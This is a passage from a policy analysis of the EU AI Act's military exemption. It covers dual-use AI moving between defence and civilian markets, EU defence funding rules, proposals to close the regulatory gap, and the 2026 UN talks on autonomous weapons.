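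A company that sells a language model to the public keeps these duties when an army starts using the model, but the army's own system, such as a program that summarises intelligence reports, is exempt. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exempt a company that supplies a general-purpose model only to defence ministries, because it covers AI systems and does not mention models. The exclusion for research and development in Article 2(8) covers "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the legislators would have named models in Article 2(3) if they had meant to exempt them. The company could answer that regulating the model would in effect regulate the exempt system built on it, and that the Act must not affect the states' competence over national security. The literal reading fits the text better, though it oddly allows EU regulators to ask for the documentation of a model that only armies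 use.

Few defence companies will train such a model from scratch, and more will take an existing one and train it further on military material. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, further training can make a company the provider of the modified model, so the question may also arise for firms that do not think of themselves as model developers.

Recital 24 covers systems that move from one use to another. It does not cover labelled images, a trained component or an engineer who moves to the company's civilian division, though these are probably more common ways for military work to reach civilian products. If a FaRADAI partner put its recognition model into a surveillance system for commercial ports, that would be a new civilian system, and its provider would have the ordinary duties regardless of the model's military origin.

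If the new system is high-risk, the Act's data rules apply to its training data, wherever the data came from. Under the amended Article 25(4), a supplier of models, tools or components for such a system must also agree in writing to give the provider the information needed for compliance. This duty is firmer than the one on a military system's original provider, because the supplier cannot avoid it by adding a statement to the manual. Only suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, and the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

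The AI Act does not reach the know-how that companies gain from military work. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) asked what keeps knowledge, data and tools from passing between the military and civilian work of Indra and HENSOLDT, a German defence electronics company that takes part in FaRADAI. Besliu reports that neither company had answered. HENSOLDT said that it had not deployed its mission computers, which can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft, for civilian purposes. It would be reasonable to ask companies to keep military data separate from their civilian work, but stopping engineers from applying what they have learned would be unworkable and would conflict with the EDF's aim of promoting innovation.

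### Does the check come too late?

Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights told Besliu that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late. By then, Ajanovic argues, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model, or which assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that systems developed with military data may fail EU standards when repurposed, and that systems that keep changing would need continuous monitoring. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, asks which military systems may be repurposed at all, and for which civilian fields.

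In principle, the Act's rules for high-risk systems address much of this. The provider must document the system's design and the origin of its training data, monitor the system after sale and repeat the assessment after a substantial change. Article 74 gives the supervisory authorities access to the training data. A provider that cannot produce the evidence is not allowed to sell the system. If some military systems fail, as Slijper predicts, the Act may therefore be working as intended.

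Civilian developers also collect their data and train their models before any conformity assessment, but they know from the start that they will need the records. A company with only military customers has no such reason to note where each image came from, and some of what it does note will be classified. Ajanovic's argument is best understood as one about records, and it is persuasive in that form, because if an engineer made a decision about data in 2023 and never wrote it down, nobody can reconstruct it in 2028.

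Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, objects that military AI is already governed by procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". These standards may well produce good records of a system's reliability, but there is less reason to expect records of whether it makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, which a police force would need to know.

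The critics' case is stronger where the high-risk duties do not apply. Constantino and van der Linden think a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk. That is a fair guess for policing and border control, but the alert-only version of EU-GUARDIAN would not be high-risk, so the Act would not require its training to be examined at any stage. A police force that takes over an army's system is also badly placed, because the supplier can easily decline to help. Constantino and van der Linden also ask what guarantees that anyone will comply. If an army lends a drone for an afternoon, the loan does not appear in any sales register, and the Act depends on the borrower to report itself.

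Ajanovic also objects that military systems are designed around surveillance and treat people as potential threats, and that this design persists when the systems move to civilian use. No paperwork would resolve this objection. It is a serious one for cameras that a city might install after an army has finished with them, but it has little force against cyber defence, where a grid operator wants unfamiliar traffic treated as a potential threat.

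### Public money for both markets

AI was already moving between military and civilian uses before the AI Act. Valentina Carraro's *How the hype around AI helps to legitimise the militarisation*, a guest blog for the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, describes COMPASS2020, a project on unmanned vehicles that brought research institutes and coast guards together with the arms producers Airbus and Naval Group. Since 2025, the EU has deliberately funded such overlap.

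Until December 2025, Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funded only civil applications and left defence to the EDF. The European Union's *Incentivising defence-related investment in the EU budget* (2025), a regulation from that month, made an exception for the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that backs young technology companies. The EIC's Accelerator scheme may now support innovations with potential dual uses, "while advancing civilian application use", and a related scheme may invest in critical defence technologies. The regulation also opened the Digital Europe Programme to dual-use projects and allows a project to combine funding from the EDF and another EU programme, as long as they do not cover the same costs.

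The Commission put the exception into practice in June 2026. Companies developing dual-use technologies, including AI, can apply for grants of up to EUR 2.5 million and equity investments of up to EUR 30 million (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026). A separate call offers EUR 100 million for defence companies, the first time an EU programme has taken direct stakes in them. In October the Council adopted AGILE, a EUR 115 million programme for smaller companies that develop new and disruptive defence products (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026).

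These sums are small compared with the EDF's budget, but they go to start-ups, which can rarely afford to maintain separate military and civilian products. If a start-up develops inspection software with an Accelerator grant, its first large customer may be a defence ministry, whose use the Act will not cover. A start-up that builds a drone detector with AGILE money may later offer it to airports, and will then need records that its military customers never requested.

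A company's source of funding also affects how easily it can rely on the exemption. An EDF research grant is evidence that a product has an exclusively military purpose, but an Accelerator grant for a dual-use product is evidence against this, because the company has promised to advance a civilian use. If the company later told a regulator that the same product was exclusively military, its grant application would be evidence against that claim.

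## Proposals to close the gap and the arguments against them

Critics of the military exemption have proposed narrowing it, writing a separate law for military AI, attaching stricter conditions to EU defence money, tracking funded systems after a project ends, and negotiating an international treaty. These proposals face very different legal obstacles. The European Parliament and member governments can set new funding conditions in the law on the EDF's successor, which is still under negotiation. A comprehensive EU law on military AI would probably require a change to the EU treaties. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a single government can block an agreement.

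### Narrowing the exemption

In 2021, during the drafting of the Act, ECNL and its allies, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, made the most precise request. They wanted the Act to exempt only AI used exclusively for military or defence operations "under the exclusive remit" of the EU's common foreign and security policy. They also wanted authorities to assess whether each national security exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate.

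Read literally, the amendment would have applied the Act to military AI used for national defence. The common foreign and security policy covers EU missions, but an army guarding its own country acts under national authority. A drone would therefore have been exempt on an EU peacekeeping mission but subject to the Act at its home base. ECNL probably did not intend this, since its proposed recital still cited the member states' own defence policies as a reason for the exemption.

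Narrowing Article 2(3) would require an amendment proposed by the Commission and adopted by both Parliament and at least 55% of the EU's governments, representing at least 65% of its population. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 amended Article 2 but left the exemption unchanged. Ajanovic of EDRi calls for "meaningful prohibitions, safeguards, oversight and human rights protections" for military and national security AI, but in Besliu's account the demand is not tied to a particular law. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) is even less specific and counts the exclusion among the gaps that leave "room for future action".

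Since Annex III does not list weapons, deleting the exemption would mostly affect an army's ordinary software. A program that ranked recruits could be high-risk as an employment tool, and the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces might apply in barracks. To regulate targeting software as high-risk, legislators would also have to add it to Annex III, and member states would object that the EU has no power to do so.

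### A separate law for military AI

A law written for military AI could deal with targeting directly. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, proposes one that would copy the AI Act's risk categories and cover exclusively military and dual-use systems, from research to battlefield use. Such a law could ban lethal autonomous weapons as an unacceptable risk. The proposal draws on *Why the EU Must Now Tackle the Risks Posed by Military AI*, a 2023 commentary by Rosanna Fanni for the Brussels think tank CEPS. Torregrosa Basco wrote the paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, so the idea does not come only from digital rights groups and peace campaigners.

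Torregrosa Basco concedes that such a comprehensive law would probably need a treaty change, which all 27 member states would have to ratify. The paper's fallback is a law limited to research, development and market entry, based on powers the EU already has. The Commission has proposed neither.

In 2018 the European Parliament called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without significant human control, and asked the Commission and member states to agree on a common position (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament speaks out against "killer robots"*). In January 2021 it called for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Tigner, *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*). These resolutions are not binding, and only the Commission can propose an EU law.

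The European Parliament's resolution of January 2026, *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), has a different emphasis. It passed by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. Members wanted all military use of drones to comply with international law, including human rights law, but they also wanted the EU to respect national sovereignty under Articles 4(2) and 42(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Their requests, as summarised in the European Commission's reply, *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), included easier access to finance, less administration and faster deployment. The resolution suggests that a majority for strict EU rules on military AI would be hard to assemble. It does not prove that Parliament has given up on a ban, because a resolution on drones was always likely to focus on industry.

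### Who has the power to regulate military AI

The governments' main argument rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains each member state's sole responsibility and the EU must respect essential state functions, including territorial defence. The AI Act allows a supervisory authority to order a product's withdrawal. If that power extended to air defence systems, officials who don't answer to voters for the country's survival could disarm part of its army during a war, and a government might reasonably refuse to allow that.

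During the drafting, ECNL cited the Court of Justice's case law on national security and replied that the Act regulates the supply and use of products and leaves security policy to the states. ECNL described the Act's requirements as basic, saying they mostly require systems to be accurate, robust and secure. This answer is fair for a product on sale but weaker for a system already in service, because a duty to monitor a weapon or suspend its use affects how an army fights.

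The EU has legislated on the defence market before. *EDF 2.0* (Taylor, 2026) describes two 2009 directives, one on the procurement of defence equipment and one on its transfer between member states. The procurement directive did little to stop governments favouring their own companies, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union let them avoid competitive tenders by invoking national security. The EU could probably adopt a market law on military AI, but governments could try to use the same article to exempt the systems they cared about most.

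The EDF itself is the best reply to the competence argument. The Treaty on European Union bars the EU budget from paying for "operations having military or defence implications", so the legislators based the Fund on the EU's powers over industry and research. They attached the ethics rule in Article 7 and the weapons ban in Article 10(6), and every government voted for the result. The EU can therefore set strict ethical conditions on its own defence spending. No company has to apply for a grant, and a state that dislikes the conditions can pay for the work itself.

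The precedent does not show that the EU can regulate how armies use AI. The treaty article on industry expressly rules out harmonising national laws, and the article on research lets the EU run programmes without preventing member states from running their own. This also weakens Torregrosa Basco's fallback, since the EU's power to fund research does not let it license a national defence laboratory's experiments. The fallback would have to rest mainly on the EU's internal market powers, where Article 346 applies.

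### Conditions on EU defence money

Torregrosa Basco also proposes "conditionality clauses" that would restrict EU-funded work on AI that is too dangerous to human life and dignity, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Article 10(6) already excludes some of these weapons, so a new clause would matter mainly if it went further. It could define "meaningful human control", for example, or cover software that recommends targets to a human operator. It could also require tests of the finished system, which the current ethics check does not require.

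Some of these proposals need no new law. For example, the Commission could use the grant agreements of ethically sensitive projects to require better records of training data. A rule for every project would have to be in the Fund's regulation, which is about to be replaced.

The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034, which would absorb the EDF along with civilian research programmes and support for strategic industries. Taylor puts the total at EUR 410 billion, of which EUR 125 billion would go to defence and space. The proposal would repeal the EDF Regulation, including Articles 7 and 10(6), so the ethics procedure and the weapons ban will survive only if the new legislation contains equivalents. Critics can seek amendments to the proposal, and this approach may work, since Parliament added the weapons ban to the original EDF proposal.

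The 2028–2034 budget is still under negotiation, and members debated it again in late November, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The sum could shrink considerably. For the current period, the governments and Parliament cut the Commission's proposal for the EDF from EUR 11.45 billion to EUR 7.01 billion (in 2018 prices).

Even strict conditions on EDF funding would not affect most military AI. By Taylor's figures, the EDF supplies about 15% of defence research and development funding in the EU, though about half of what countries spend on it jointly. A government that wanted to avoid the conditions could fund the project nationally, which would be easier for France than for Estonia.

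Taylor wants EU research funding to be dual-use "by default", for reasons of security and efficiency. This would also bring more systems under the AI Act, because a product offered for both military and civilian purposes must comply with it. Advocates of tighter rules have paid little attention to this option, perhaps because it involves spending more civilian research money on defence.

National defence ministries could also set conditions in their procurement contracts. States are changing their procurement procedures to adopt military AI faster, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) recommends that they use the same changes to carry out their legal obligations and their commitments on responsible AI. A contract clause would cover any system a ministry buys, whoever paid for the research, and no EU institution would have to act. The drawback is that the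 ministry itself would decide whether to insist on the clause, and it may be under pressure to buy quickly.

### Tracking, secrecy and defence standards

Once an EDF project ends, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to its AI. Besliu contrasts this with the US Department of Defense, whose Chief Digital and AI Office oversees systems from development through deployment. Gambula of Lexify answers that the EU "certainly cannot operate like the US" because its members are sovereign. Commission spokesperson Regnier told Besliu that the EDF is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that".

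The EU could still require a company that built recognition software with EU money to report who had bought it, even though it could not supervise a Spanish brigade's use of that software. The EDF Regulation already makes companies report some transfers of results outside the EU, so requiring them to report sales inside the EU would extend an existing practice. The new requirement would need an article in the successor regulation or a clause in the grant agreements. Besliu identifies the gap but proposes no such clause, and tracking remains the least developed of the reform ideas.

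Defenders of the exemption can also point to the need for secrecy. If the conditions in which a model fails to recognise a tank were made public, an enemy could use them to hide its tanks. The customer's name may also be sensitive, because an enemy could learn from it which equipment to expect.

Secrecy is a good reason to keep files out of public databases, but not to keep them from everyone outside the army. The AI Act already deals with a similar problem in policing. Under Article 78, when a police or immigration authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Cleared inspectors could work in the same way for EDF projects if the states agreed to admit them, though the states do not always give even the Commission automatic access.

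Gambula proposes instead using standards that defence bodies already share. The European Defence Standards Reference System collects technical standards, and governments have made commitments on developing equipment together under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for joint defence projects. These standards and commitments could serve as a common baseline for EU-funded projects, with each state making the final decision.

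Gambula regards military standards as mandatory in practice, yet says national authorities "can choose to adopt" these European frameworks. Both may be true, since a ministry can make any standard binding by putting it in a contract. But leaving the choice to national authorities means that the same EDF-funded model could have to pass demanding tests in one country and few in another.

### What international law offers instead

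There is a good case for leaving military AI to public international law, as the legislators did in Recital 24. The law of armed conflict was made for situations in which killing can be lawful, and it requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. The AI Act's tests of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights are poorly suited to decisions about lethal force. Unlike an EU regulation, a treaty can also bind an adversary.

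However, the existing law gives engineers little practical guidance. It forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering, but it does not specify how a developer should test whether a model recognises surrender, one of the difficulties Torregrosa Basco raises. In Resolution 79/239 of 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that humanitarian and human rights law apply at every stage of military AI's life cycle, but the resolution is not binding. The US-led political declaration on responsible military AI is not binding either. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Torregrosa Basco expects the Trump administration to abandon it.

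Torregrosa Basco wants a binding agreement on human control and accountability. It would be either a new treaty or a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 12 November 2026 Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation to cover technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports a vote of 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions.

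The Convention's review conference opened in Geneva four days later. Fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy and Ireland, had called for a firm mandate to negotiate. The Ireland-led group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, put the number of states supporting binding rules at 98 halfway through the conference.

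The Convention works by consensus, so 98 supporters were not enough. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states, in line with humanitarian law. Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, who followed the drafting, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text was weakened overnight. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m. there was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

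States now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026), which could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while campaigners said the mandate was watered down. The framework that the AI Act's legislators preferred will therefore probably have no specific rules on autonomous weapons for at least two years.

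The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU has signed it. The convention does not close the gap, because its Article 3 excludes matters of national defence, as does the organisation's founding statute of 1949. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided that they respect international law.

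European governments that relied on international law in 2024 tried to strengthen it in 2026 and failed. They could still adopt among themselves the rules they sought in Geneva, or join a treaty negotiated outside the Convention, as many did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, which is a serious objection for governments that fear one-sided restraint.

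### The cost of delay

Tevian Thomson argues in an October brief for the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026) that armies which adopt new technology quickly gain an advantage over slower ones, and that Europe risks falling behind in AI. In June the United States restricted foreign access to some of its most advanced models, which Thomson treats as a warning against dependence. On this view, if European developers are slow, European armies may have to fight with worse tools or with foreign ones that another government can switch off.

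Torregrosa Basco recounts that some governments made a commercial version of the argument in the last weeks of the AI Act negotiations, objecting that restrictions would make European companies less competitive. Speed has since become a priority for the legislators too. In September 2026 Parliament approved a default limit of 42 working days for deciding on permits for defence projects such as factories, after which an unanswered application counts as approved (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures*, 2026). The stated reason for a new EU defence innovation programme is that fast, cheap innovation has become critical since Russia's invasion of Ukraine (European Parliament, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme*, 2026).

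Delay does cause military harm, but ethics rules are a small part of the delay that Taylor documents. Taylor blames annual budgeting, a lack of co-financing from member states, national secrecy rules and export controls. Researchers complain that the paperwork for sharing project information across borders can be as onerous as that for exporting a finished weapon. Ukraine fields new equipment within weeks largely because its engineers work alongside the soldiers who use it, and removing an ethics form from an EDF application would not reproduce that collaboration.

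Some analysts who want faster adoption also want to keep safeguards. In a November brief, ICDS called on European allies to accelerate the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI, and contrasted Europe's concern for accountability with Washington's growing preference for speed. Safeguards can also save time, because an army is delayed if a system fails in the field and has to go back to the manufacturer.

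How much a rule delays an army depends on when it applies. If an outside body had to reassess a drone's software after every significant update, a unit could wait months to install an anti-jamming fix that its engineers had written in a day. A duty to record where the training data came from would take the developer some working hours, but the unit could still install the fix that evening.
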